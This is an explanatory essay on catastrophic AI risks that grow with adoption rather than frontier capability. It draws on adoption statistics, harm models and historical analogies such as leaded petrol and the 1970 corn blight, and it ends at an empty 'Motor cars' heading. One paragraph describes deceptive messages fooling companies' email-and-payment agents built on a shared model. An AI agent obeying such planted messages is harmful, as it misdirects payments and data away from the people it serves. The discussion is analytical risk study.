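# Catastrophic AI risks that grow with adoption rather than with frontier capability

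## Capability, adoption and the usual division of AI risks

Catastrophic AI risks are risks of society-wide or larger harm that AI systems could cause or help people cause. Most policy debate ties these risks to the abilities of the most advanced models, but some may depend more on how many people and institutions use AI, and for what. A model that can guide someone through making a biological weapon is dangerous even with a single user, whereas a mediocre model that decides who gets a loan becomes dangerous only when it is widely used. At one bank it is a nuisance, but if every bank uses it, its mistakes cut off the same borrowers everywhere at once.

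Four AI risks depend on widespread use. Many users of the same model could fail together (correlated failure). Traders who rely on AI could all buy or sell at once (herding). AI could take over work faster than the economy creates new jobs (mass displacement). People could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over one small role after another (gradual disempowerment).

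### Systems, capability and adoption

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions, write and code. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, often a language model, on which many companies build their own products. An AI agent uses a model to carry out a task in several steps with tools such as a web browser, without a person directing each step. According to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026), OpenAI's agent Dots works on its own virtual computer and can book a restaurant or order groceries.

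Frontier capability is what the most capable AI models can do, whoever uses them. If a laboratory builds a model that finds unknown flaws in well-defended software, frontier capability has risen, even if only twenty people can use the model.

Adoption is the extent to which AI is in use, and diffusion is the process by which adoption rises over time. Adoption has three parts. Breadth is the share of people and organisations that use AI. In a town with ten medical practices, for example, it is the share of practices that use AI at all. Depth is the share of their tasks and decisions that these users hand to AI. One practice may let AI draft its reminder letters, while another lets it decide which patients a doctor sees first. Concentration is the share of total use that relies on the same few models or suppliers. If the ten practices buy ten different products that all run on the same foundation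 model, concentration is high.

The parts of adoption can change independently. If all ten practices in a town use AI for letters, adoption is broad but shallow, and an outage means staff spend an afternoon typing. If three practices have handed over their triage to one supplier, a survey would count fewer users, but the harm would be greater when the supplier's model goes wrong.

### Two scales of catastrophe

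People use "catastrophic" for events of very different sizes, and a good deal of disagreement about AI risk comes from mixing them up. The largest are existential or permanent losses, in which humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control over its own future. The next largest are severe society-wide crises, such as an economic depression or the collapse of essential services like electricity, payments or hospital care. These can kill many people and ruin many more, but societies have recovered from such crises before.

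Correlated failure, herding and mass displacement are risks of a severe society-wide crisis. The failure of a model that thousands of hospitals or banks rely on could stop services that people need to live. Herding could cause a market crash that brings on a depression, and a sudden loss of jobs could bring one on more slowly. Gradual disempowerment is the only one of the four said to risk permanent loss. Its proponents hold that people could give up so much influence that they could not take it back. These risks can worsen one another, since workers who lose their jobs also lose some bargaining power, but evidence that AI could cause a depression does not establish that people could permanently lose their influence.

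AI developers use their own thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out when a model needs special safeguards, counts a harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. This threshold is far below an existential loss, and a serious banking crisis would meet it.

### The usual division

The usual view is that an AI catastrophe would require frontier models with new and extremely dangerous capabilities, while everyday harms depend on adoption. On this view, biased hiring tools, chatbots that give bad medical advice and automated fraud grow roughly in proportion to use, and society can deal with them as it does with other faulty products. Few people would state the division this bluntly, but it shapes what developers test for and when they hold a model back.

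There are good reasons for the usual division. Some harms need only one capable system and one user. If a model can guide a person with modest training through making a pathogen, the number of other users hardly matters, except that more users raise the odds that one of them is a terrorist. The time to prevent such harms is therefore before release, when the developer can test the model and withhold it. Harms that build up with use usually leave time to notice them, and they tend to be the responsibility of an existing body, such as a bank supervisor or a labour ministry.

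OpenAI's framework puts this reasoning into practice. It tracks three areas of capability and sets two thresholds in each.

| Area | "High" threshold | "Critical" threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model gives a novice real help, beyond the tools of 2021, in creating a known threat | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production cycle of a biological threat without human intervention |
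| Cybersecurity | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating them against reasonably hardened targets | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems on its own, or devises and executes new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | The model has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | The model fully automates AI research, or speeds it up about fivefold for several months |

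A model at the High level in biology or cybersecurity needs safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases it. At the Critical level the duties begin during development, and the 2025 text commits the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Every entry in the table describes something a model can do, regardless of how many customers it has.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the strictest tier in the company's framework. OpenAI had said in August 2026 that it first published the framework in December 2023, well before any model came near these levels. The company is now revising it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the rewrite came after Astra approached the Critical level,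 and that OpenAI's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%.

The revision seems unlikely to change what triggers the safeguards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that by December 2026 OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman were proposing that companies prove they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set capability limit. They would base the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts how a text continues, together with other tests. Others take this approach too. OpenAI acknowledges in the 2025 framework that Meta's framework informed its criteria and that some of its reporting parallels Anthropic's, and legislators have also written capability thresholds into law.

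OpenAI's criteria for tracking a capability closely explain why risks that grow with adoption are excluded. The risk a capability creates must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and "instantaneous or irremediable". "Measurable" means that tests of the model's capability closely reflect the potential for harm. "Net new" means that nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021. "Instantaneous or irremediable" means that the harm strikes at once or has no feasible remedy.

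The model that every bank uses for its loans would meet the severity criterion. It would probably fail on measurement, because laboratory tests can't measure how many banks rely on it. It might well fail on novelty too, since banks caused crises without AI long before 2021. Mass displacement would be hard to fit under the last criterion, because unemployment builds up over months or years and governments have ways to respond. Gradual disempowerment is also slow, but if those who warn of it are right, it is irremediable, so it could meet that criterion and still fail on measurement.

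OpenAI says it handles many lesser harms by other means, and a company deciding whether to release a model has reason to focus on what its own tests can detect. So the thresholds leave out adoption because of the framework's purpose, and the omission is weak evidence that the risks of adoption are small.

Some researchers reject the division. The position paper *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (2026) argues that "sociopolitical risks" come from widespread deployment rather than from individual outputs, and that they appear with current capabilities. It defines these risks as threats to a society's capacity to work out its interests and act on them through its institutions. Its examples are government agencies overwhelmed by machine-written submissions, control over infrastructure concentrated in a few hands, and public debate reduced to artificial agreement. The paper does not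 measure how large these effects are. It also distinguishes them from existential risks, so it leaves open whether adoption alone could lead to a permanent loss.

### How far adoption has got

AI use among individuals was very widespread by the end of 2026. In December, dpa-AFX reported OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers. A month earlier, OpenAI's Adam Fry had told the journalist Kantrowitz that the last 200 million of those users had arrived within 60 days (*OpenAI: ChatGPT Search Is About 20% of Google's*, 2026). These are OpenAI's own counts, and a weekly user may have asked only one question.

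Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely between surveys. The best regular measure for the United States is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. In mid-November 2025, 17.3% of firms reported using AI in the previous two weeks, and by early October 2026 the share was 24.6%, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. The table's latest figure, for the two weeks to 1 November, is 25.0%.

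That last figure needs some care because the Bureau has changed its question twice, as Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026) describes. Until November 2025, the survey asked about AI "in producing goods or services". It then began asking about any business function, which raised the numbers. In October 2026, after an executive order renamed the technology, the question began to ask about "Super Intelligence", with a note that the term used to be AI. In the first results after that change, the share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*, though nobody has shown that the new name caused the increase. The rise in reported AI use from November 2025 to early October 2026 is a safer comparison because the wording stayed the same over that period.

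Large firms are well ahead in adopting AI. Willison's six-survey average for businesses with 250 or more employees was 40.7% in October. This matters for estimates of exposure because large firms employ more people. The Census working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, but 32% when weighted by employment. The gap is wider in the rich countries of the OECD, where 20.3% of all firms and 52.1% of large ones used AI in 2025, according to Kommersant's *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026).

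Other surveys report much higher figures. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively use AI. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reported 86% among 2,473 alumni of a Goldman Sachs programme for small businesses, whose firms are not typical of small businesses in general. Headline figures for AI adoption therefore range from a quarter to nearly nine tenths of firms, partly because they cover different populations.

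None of these numbers is a good measure of how deeply AI is used. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. In the Goldman Sachs sample, only 18% of businesses using AI had fully integrated it into their core operations.

Agents are a better sign of deep adoption than chatbots, because a firm that uses them has handed over whole sequences of work. The main recent source is McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), a survey that drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June. About two in ten respondents said their organisation was scaling agents across the enterprise, against 47% for chatbots. Fullstory's *58 AI adoption statistics for enterprise leaders in 2026* (2026), a software vendor's digest of the survey, reports that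 40% of organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share among smaller ones stayed at 22%. The shares are lower within any single function, at 12% in IT and 3% in manufacturing, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. "Scaling" is the respondents' own description, and it does not show how much an agent may decide without a person's approval.

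Spending data show that the depth of AI adoption varies widely between firms. Inc. Russia reported October 2026 figures from the payments company Ramp, which tracks more than 85,000 American firms. The median firm spent $16.32 on AI per employee per month. Among the 1% of firms that spent most, the median was $10,200, more than 600 times as much. Ramp's chief economist estimated that about 1% of the firms account for 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from the sample.

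The same data give a rough idea of market concentration. Of the firms that paid for AI, 44.8% used Anthropic's models and 40.6% used OpenAI's, so the market relies heavily on two suppliers, though some firms surely pay both. Ramp's clients are more digital than American businesses as a whole, and its records omit free tools, employees' private subscriptions and what the models are used for. Ramp and the Census both count a bank that drafts its newsletters with a paid chatbot the same as a bank that lets a model decide its loans.

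## What it means for a risk to grow with adoption

The number of AI users is a poor measure of danger unless we also know how harm changes as that number rises. We can write the expected harm from AI as a function H(c, a), where c is frontier capability and a is adoption. A risk grows with adoption if H rises with a while c is held fixed, and it grows with capability if H rises with c while a is held fixed. Most risks grow with both, so the important question is which one determines whether the harm becomes catastrophic.

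Economists have published functions of this kind. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector either keeps an old technology or switches to a new one that may turn out to have harmful uses. If it does, the damage is

D = (sum of δᵢ over the sectors that have switched) × Q

where Q is the quality of the new technology and δᵢ is the harm in sector i per unit of quality. Suppose three sectors have harm rates of 1, 2 and 5, and quality is 10. If only the two safer sectors switch, the damage is 30. If all three switch, it is 80, and if quality then doubles, it is 160. If no sector switches, the damage is zero however good the technology is.

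In this model, faster progress can be a reason to adopt more slowly. Damage rises with the technology's quality, and some sectors can't switch back after a disaster, so early adoption is riskier when the technology is improving quickly. Acemoglu and Lensman assume, rather than measure, that damage is proportional to quality. For simplicity, they also assume that the chance of a disaster doesn't depend on how many sectors have switched, which would be wrong for any disaster that only widespread use can cause.

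The link between capability and damage may also depend on how much users let AI do. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models how firms deploy AI. In its model, a more capable system does more damage after a break-in only if the firm has also given it more authority. For example, a mediocre assistant with access to the payroll could do more harm than a brilliant one that can read only the company's public website.

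Nobody has estimated H for AI as a whole. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, warns that better benchmark scores don't translate directly into harm and calls for models that connect capability and deployment to the resulting harm. The hospital, job and phishing figures below are therefore invented, only to illustrate the logic.

### The fixed-capability test

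Suppose AI companies stopped improving their models today, but firms, governments and households kept adopting the existing ones until adoption reached its maximum. The fixed-capability test is whether this would make possible a catastrophe that was not possible before.

A risk passes the strong form of the test if the answer is yes with today's models. In terms of H, harm is below the catastrophic level at today's adoption and above it at the ceiling, with c unchanged. A risk passes the weak form if the catastrophe requires better models than today's, but whether it then happens depends on adoption. Suppose a future model can run a company without human managers. One such company would have little effect on society, but an economy made up of them might leave people with little say over it.

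In the weak form, "low adoption" has to mean a few users rather than none. A model with no users does no harm, so every risk would meet the definition if low adoption included zero users.

If a risk passes the strong form, halting frontier progress would not remove it, because the dangerous models already exist. If it passes only the weak form, society could prevent the catastrophe by limiting either capability or adoption.

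*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar point about a single deployment, noting that connecting a model to operational systems may change its risk profile even if the model itself stays the same. The test applies this reasoning to a whole society.

The main difficulty is that capability and adoption rarely change independently. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) predicts that more capable systems will spread more widely, which is plausible, since people take up tools that work. Adoption of today's models therefore probably has a lower ceiling than adoption of better ones, and nobody knows where that ceiling is. Because adoption depends partly on capability, critics can also argue that an adoption risk is an indirect capability risk.

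### Four shapes of harm

Harm can rise with adoption in several ways. For example, a country might have 100 hospitals of equal size, some of which use the same diagnostic model.

If the model makes separate mistakes at each hospital, and those mistakes kill five patients per hospital each year, total harm is proportional to adoption. Under the usual division of AI risks, everyday harms are assumed to grow this way. A regulator would learn almost everything from a trial at ten hospitals, because the harm per hospital would be the same in a national rollout.

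Now suppose the model fails everywhere at once. The more hospitals are down, the further patients have to travel. If the deaths at each failed hospital equal the number of hospitals down, ten failures cost 10 × 10 = 100 lives and twenty cost 400. Harm grows with the square of simultaneous failures, so doubling adoption quadruples it. (How likely the hospitals are to fail together depends on how similar their systems are.)

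A threshold arises if the working hospitals have spare room. Suppose each of 100 hospitals can take a third more patients than usual. If 20 fail, the other 80 have room for the patients of almost 27, so everyone gets a bed. If 40 fail, the other 60 can take the patients of only 20, which leaves the patients of the remaining 20 without beds. The threshold is 25 failures, when the other 75 hospitals have just enough room.

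Harm can also fall at first and then rise as adoption grows. Suppose missed diagnoses kill 5,000 patients a year, or 50 per hospital, and the model prevents 40 of those deaths at each hospital that uses it. But once a year it fails at all of these hospitals at the same time, with the squared losses described above. Total deaths fall until 20 hospitals use the model, then rise, and are back to 5,000 a year when 40 hospitals use it.

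| Shape | What the figures count | 10% adoption | 20% adoption | 40% adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | Deaths from separate errors | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| Faster than proportional | Deaths in a joint failure | 100 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Threshold | Hospitals whose patients find no bed | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Falling, then rising | All deaths, against 5,000 with no AI | 4,700 | 4,600 | 5,000 |

The shape determines how much we can learn from experience so far. If there is a threshold, a clean record at 20% adoption is no evidence of safety at 40%. If harm falls before it rises, the early record is worse than uninformative, because it gives every hospital a good reason to join. All four shapes are therefore compatible with what we have seen so far, which is that about a quarter of American firms use AI and no AI catastrophe has occurred.

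That also makes thresholds easy to assert and hard to refute. Anyone who claims that one exists should say what runs out when adoption reaches it. In the example, spare beds run out. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which people lose the ability to diagnose unfamiliar problems. Each user benefits from AI's help but gives too little weight to society's loss of that skill, so people adopt more AI than is best for everyone and may pass the point where the skill collapses. The model shows how such a threshold could arise, but it doesn't show that a real one exists.

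### How adaptation changes the harm

The same models, adopted to the same extent, can do very different amounts of damage in two societies, depending on how well each has prepared. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm "from a given level of diffusion of a given AI capability". In the notation used here, adaptation lowers H while c and a stay fixed.

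They describe a chain of five steps from a model to its effects. Someone develops a capability, it becomes available to users (diffusion), someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, an initial harm follows, and that harm has a wider impact. Society can intervene before any of these steps. Testing models or restricting access to them affects development and diffusion, and so changes c or a. Adaptation affects the later steps in three ways.

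The running example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive message written for a particular person. A company can reduce harmful use by making its employees' names and contact details harder for criminals to find (avoidance). It can reduce the number of attacks that succeed by training staff to recognise the messages and letting only a few people open sensitive files (defence). It can also keep misleading documents on its servers, so that stolen files are worth less to a foreign power (remedy).

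Adaptation can raise the threshold at which harm begins, as well as reduce the total harm. In the hospital example, if each working hospital could take two thirds more patients instead of one third, the spare capacity would run out at 40 failures instead of 25. Every patient would then still have a bed after a joint failure at 40% adoption, even though neither the model nor the number of hospitals using it had changed.

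Bernardi and colleagues argue that society's need to adapt grows as AI becomes cheaper to build. Training GPT-3, an early large language model, cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later one company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Once many small developers can build a capability, controlling its development becomes impractical. This is a good reason to adapt, but it doesn't show that adaptation will be enough. Bernardi and colleagues make no claim about how well the measures they suggest would work, and they note that society took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely understood.

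The paper also applies the scheme to a risk that closely resembles gradual disempowerment. In this scenario, institutions hand decisions to AI because it seems more efficient, its work becomes too complex for people to check, and the institutions turn to AI auditors. Possible adaptations include limits on automation in high-stakes roles, requirements for human oversight, and powers to remove a harmful AI system from its role. These adaptations all depend on institutions that can still act, so the measures may be least effective when society most needs them.

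### Level, speed and concentration

People who say that AI is "spreading" may mean that many people already use it, that the number of users is rising quickly, or that everyone is using the same model. A change in any one of these can make the difference between safety and disaster, even if the other two stay the same.

The level of adoption can affect risk even when the pace and supplier are the same. For example, two countries each introduce the same diagnostic model at five more hospitals a year, but one stops at 20 hospitals and the other continues to 40. If each hospital has a third of its capacity spare, only the second country can run out of beds.

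The speed of adoption can matter even if the final level is the same. Suppose a country has a million clerical workers, of whom 50,000 retire or leave each year, and AI eventually takes over 400,000 of their jobs. If this takes 20 years, 20,000 jobs disappear each year, and employers can avoid dismissals by hiring fewer replacements. If it takes two years, only 100,000 workers retire or leave in that time, so employers have to dismiss another 300,000.

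Concentration alone can also determine how many people die. If 40 hospitals share one model and it fails, 1,600 people die. If the hospitals are split equally among four unrelated models that fail on different days, each failure kills 100 people, for a total of 400. No more than ten hospitals are down at a time, so they never run out of beds.

Speed matters largely because adaptation takes time. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a firm that can scale a technology up but never back down. Society learns about the dangers both by scaling the technology up and by waiting at a given scale, since some side effects take time to appear. In their model, the policy with the best worst-case result is a cap on how much the technology can grow in each period, which the regulator revises as evidence comes in. Slower growth also gives society time to develop remedies. Their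 "scale" can mean development or deployment, so the argument applies to the speed of adoption but isn't specific to it.

Some of the disagreement about how fast AI is spreading comes from mixing up these quantities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes one camp that cites ChatGPT's 100 million users within two months of launch, and another that expects liability, regulatory approval and the work of reorganising firms to hold back adoption no matter how capable the models become. Both camps could be right, because the ChatGPT figure measures how quickly people tried a chatbot, while the obstacles mostly slow the transfer of important decisions to AI.

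### Structural, accumulative and systemic risk

Several established ideas overlap with risks that grow with adoption. The oldest in AI policy is structural risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that sorting AI risks into misuse and accidents overlooks how technology changes people's incentives. They cite a common but contested account of the First World War in which Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced states to mobilise quickly and all at once. The railways worked as intended and nobody misused them. In such cases, changing one person's behaviour barely changes the risk.

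This often holds for adoption risks as well. If one of 40 hospitals gives up the shared model, 39 can still fail together. But a risk can be structural without wide adoption. Zwetsloot and Dafoe discuss the possibility that AI could help a state find its rivals' hidden nuclear forces, which might push those rivals to escalate first in a crisis. A single state with such a system could be enough to create that danger. Separate diagnostic errors, by contrast, become more numerous with adoption even if nobody's incentives change. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* adds that structure is a perspective on any risk, including accidents and misuse, rather than a separate category. Whether a risk grows with adoption is a narrower question that evidence could in principle settle.

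In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts a sudden catastrophe, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, with accumulative existential risk, in which a series of smaller disruptions weakens society's resilience until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. Her scenario is set in 2040, when AI is part of almost every aspect of daily life. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and manipulation and surveillance have eroded trust. Then an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents brings down markets, essential services and eventually international peace.

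The scenario involves a lot of adoption, but accumulation and adoption are different. Harms can accumulate for years while adoption stays flat, and a shared model can fail everywhere in an afternoon with no build-up. Some of the scenario's dangers, such as AI-designed pathogens, need few users. Kasirzadeh also has to show that the collapse would be permanent. She answers the objection that humanity survived the collapse of earlier civilisations by pointing to how tightly connected the modern world is, with COVID-19 as her example. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread everywhere, but much weaker evidence that societies could not recover from one.

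In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) makes a related argument about harms that worsen one another and so do more damage together than they would separately. He thinks catastrophe becomes more likely as AI becomes both more sophisticated and more pervasive, so his claim is about capability and adoption together. He aims only to show that this is plausible enough to investigate.

"Systemic risk" has several meanings. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses it for effects that emerge when AI becomes part of other systems, which is close to risk from adoption. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), which explains the EU's AI law, associates it mainly with the most advanced models, but says that less advanced ones may also pose systemic risks, for example through their reach. The term can thus refer to risks from adoption or from frontier capability.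 For example, one hacker with a very capable model might bring down a country's payment system, which would be a systemic harm even if nobody else used the model.

### Three hard cases

A recipe for a biological weapon is the clearest case of a capability risk. It fails both forms of the fixed-capability test because the catastrophe requires only one user, not wide adoption. Adaptation could still help, for instance by making the necessary materials harder to get.

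Openly released weights are harder to classify. Weights are the numbers that make up a model, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers, often after cheaply removing its safeguards. Suppose one downloader in a million would use such a model to build a weapon. The chance that at least one person does so is about 10% with 100,000 downloaders, 63% with a million, and nearly 100% with ten million. The likelihood of catastrophe grows with adoption, but one user is still enough to cause it, so this remains a capability risk. But if thousands of hospitals run the same free model, a flaw in it could harm patients at all of them, and that counts as a risk that grows with adoption.

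One gang with one model can send millions of phishing messages, so heavy use by a single attacker can look like widespread adoption. The harm is roughly proportional to the number of messages. If one in a thousand succeeds, a million messages produce a thousand victims, and ten million produce ten thousand. This is serious crime, but the losses are mostly separate and don't add up to a society-wide crisis.

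Attacks could become more dangerous as potential victims adopt AI, even if the attackers' models don't improve. If a company's AI agent can read its email and pay its invoices, a deceptive message can work by fooling the agent instead of a person. If most companies use agents built on the same model, a message that deceives one agent may deceive many.

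## Earlier technologies that became dangerous at mass adoption

Several older technologies did damage mainly because so many people used them, though the harm arose in different ways. Lead from petrol built up in people's bodies, and gases from old refrigerators built up in the atmosphere. Antibiotics favour the bacteria that survive them, and cars collide with other road users. In 1970, a fungus spread through American corn because most of the plants shared the same weakness.

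### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s, General Motors found that adding a little tetraethyl lead to fuel stopped engines from knocking, which happens when the fuel ignites too early. People already knew that lead was poisonous, but they disagreed about whether such small amounts, spread over so many streets, would hurt anybody.

The first warning about leaded petrol came in 1922, a year before the fuel went on sale. According to Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, the chemist Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably collect along busy roads. General Motors' chief chemist, Thomas Midgley, replied that the average street would probably have too little lead to detect, though he admitted that the company had no experimental data. He may well have been right about streets with only a few cars.

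At a government conference on leaded gasoline in 1925, the physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public noticed. Emery Hayhurst, a health official who was also a paid consultant to the maker of the lead additive, replied that 27 months of sales should have been enough to reveal any poisonings. A committee of scientists then spent seven months studying 252 garage attendants, drivers and factory workers, and found no good grounds for a ban. But it warned that widespread use might create conditions very different from the ones it had studied, and it asked for long-term research. The Public Health Service never did that research, and for the next 40 years the industry conducted and paid for all the studies.

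By 1937 at least 70% of American petrol contained lead, and by 1973 American cars were emitting about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year. The additive was still the same compound, so leaded petrol is a fairly clear example of harm that grew with adoption without a change in the technology.

Mass use also made the harm harder to see. The industry's leading toxicologist, Robert Kehoe, found lead in workers who never handled the additive and in villagers outside Mexico City, and concluded that such levels were normal and harmless. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson objected that everyone was contaminated. He and his colleagues estimated that modern bodies held about 600 times as much lead as pre-industrial ones. By then there was almost no unexposed group left for comparison. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* cites a survey from 1976 to 1980 in which 99.8% of young American children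 had blood lead above 5 micrograms per decilitre. The current American threshold for intervention is 3.5.

The US Environmental Protection Agency ordered a phase-down of lead in petrol in 1973, 51 years after Clark's letter. Even then, many health experts doubted the need for it. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* describes their concern that a campaign against leaded petrol would draw money away from dealing with lead paint. General Motors' earlier decision to fit catalytic converters helped the phase-down, because lead ruins the converters. Between 1976 and 1980, the amount of lead used in petrol halved and the average American's blood lead fell by 37%.

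Most of the damage was permanent for people who had already grown up with leaded petrol. In *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) combined national blood surveys with population data and a standard estimate of how much IQ a child loses at each level of lead. They estimated that Americans alive in 2015 had lost 824 million IQ points, an average of 2.6 per person and 5.9 for those born between 1966 and 1970. They expect the total to still be 709 million in 2030. These figures only approximate the harm from leaded petrol, because they cover lead from every source and the researchers had to infer blood levels before 1976 from petrol sales. But they regard petrol as the dominant source from the 1940s to the late 1980s. A loss of two or three points is too small for a doctor to notice in any one child.

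### Chlorofluorocarbons

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were introduced as a safer alternative to earlier refrigerants, which could burn, corrode metal and kill people. CFCs did none of these things. Visionlearning's *Scientific Research* reports that Freon, a brand of CFC, had 15% of the refrigerant market by 1938. A single aerosol can powered by CFCs had no measurable effect on the atmosphere, but the same source reports that sales of these cans had reached 2.3 billion a year by 1968.

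In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that the gases' stability was itself the danger. CFCs don't wash out in rain or break down in the lower atmosphere, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine atoms (Cl). The chlorine then destroys ozone (O₃) in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out of the second step unchanged and can start again, so a small quantity of chlorine destroys a great deal of ozone. Molina and Rowland estimated that the gases would last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere, and they thought the atmosphere could absorb only a limited amount of chlorine. They added that because the gases take years to rise, any damage would probably keep increasing for some time after people first saw it.

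This warning was based on theory, since no one had yet observed a loss of ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported large losses over Antarctica, and in September 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol to control CFC emissions, as Rowland recounted in *This Week's Citation Classic* (1987). The protocol worked, though slowly. In *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion by Chlorofluorocarbons (Nobel Lecture)* (1996), Rowland reported that the concentrations of some CFCs had already peaked, but he still expected large Antarctic losses every spring until the middle of this century.

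### Antibiotics

Suppose one bacterium in a million happens to resist an antibiotic. The drug kills the others, the survivor multiplies, and its descendants may infect someone else. The first patient usually still gets better, with the help of the immune system, so the treatment was worthwhile. The harm falls on later patients, and it depends on how much of the drug everyone uses, on farms as well as in medicine. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned of resistance in his 1945 Nobel lecture, when mass production had just begun.

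The best current estimates of deaths from antimicrobial resistance come from Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues (2024), in *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021*. They estimate that 1.14 million fewer people would have died in 2021 if every resistant infection had instead responded to drugs, and 4.71 million fewer if nobody had caught those infections at all. The first figure is the better measure of the effect of resistance itself, and they forecast that it will reach 1.91 million in 2050.

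These deaths depend on more than how heavily antibiotics are used. Between 1990 and 2021 they fell by more than half among children under five and rose by over 80% among people aged 70 or more. Children caught fewer serious infections, so fewer died of resistant ones, while the world's population grew older. Naghavi and colleagues also estimate that better care of severe infections and better access to antibiotics could prevent 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050, while new drugs for one major group of bacteria could prevent 11 million. Some countries would therefore gain from using more antibiotics, and a uniform cap on use would cause deaths there.

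Effective action against antibiotic resistance has hardly begun. The World Health Organization adopted a global plan in 2015, 70 years after Fleming warned of the problem in his Nobel lecture, and countries have funded and carried out their own plans unevenly since then.

### The 1970 corn blight

Companies that produce hybrid corn seed have to stop one parent variety from fertilising itself, which they used to do by pulling off its tassels by hand. Plants with an inherited trait called "Texas male-sterile cytoplasm" produce no working pollen, which makes this work unnecessary. Seed companies used the trait widely from the early 1960s, and 85 to 90% of the 1970 crop carried it, according to NASA. The companies did not know that the trait also made plants susceptible to a new strain of southern corn leaf blight.

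There were signs of trouble beforehand. *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (Bruns, 2017) reports that scientists found the new strain in the Philippines in 1961 and that it had reached the American Corn Belt by 1969. *Yellow Leaf Blight of Corn* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2025) describes a trial in which two researchers planted inbred lines that were genetically identical except for the Texas trait. Only the lines with the trait succumbed to yellow leaf blight, a different disease. This strongly suggested that the trait itself was the weakness, but most of the country's seed already carried it.

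Bruns puts the loss at 15% of the crop, worth $1 billion at the time. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (2024) estimates 16%, or about $8 billion in today's money. Even if all the lost corn carried the trait, more than four fifths of the susceptible crop survived. Uniformity determined how much corn was at risk, but the amount that died also depended on where the fungus spread and, by some accounts, on the weather.

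The National Academy of Sciences also examined other crops, and its 1972 report, *Genetic Vulnerability of Major Crops*, concluded that American crop production in general was genetically vulnerable. *Genetic Diversity in Major Farm Crops on the Farm and in Reserve* summarises the advice as growing more varieties of each crop and making the varieties that breeders release more diverse.

The epidemic was over within a year. Seed companies could go back to ordinary plants and remove the tassels by hand. A reader's comment on Agricultural Biodiversity Weblog's *Blight is right* (2012) suggests that resistant seed may have covered as much as half the acreage in 1971. The comment is weak evidence for that figure, but the figure fits the rapid recovery. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned* questions the usual account of the trait as a catastrophic mistake, and the labour the trait saved for a decade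 should count in its favour.

### Motor cars

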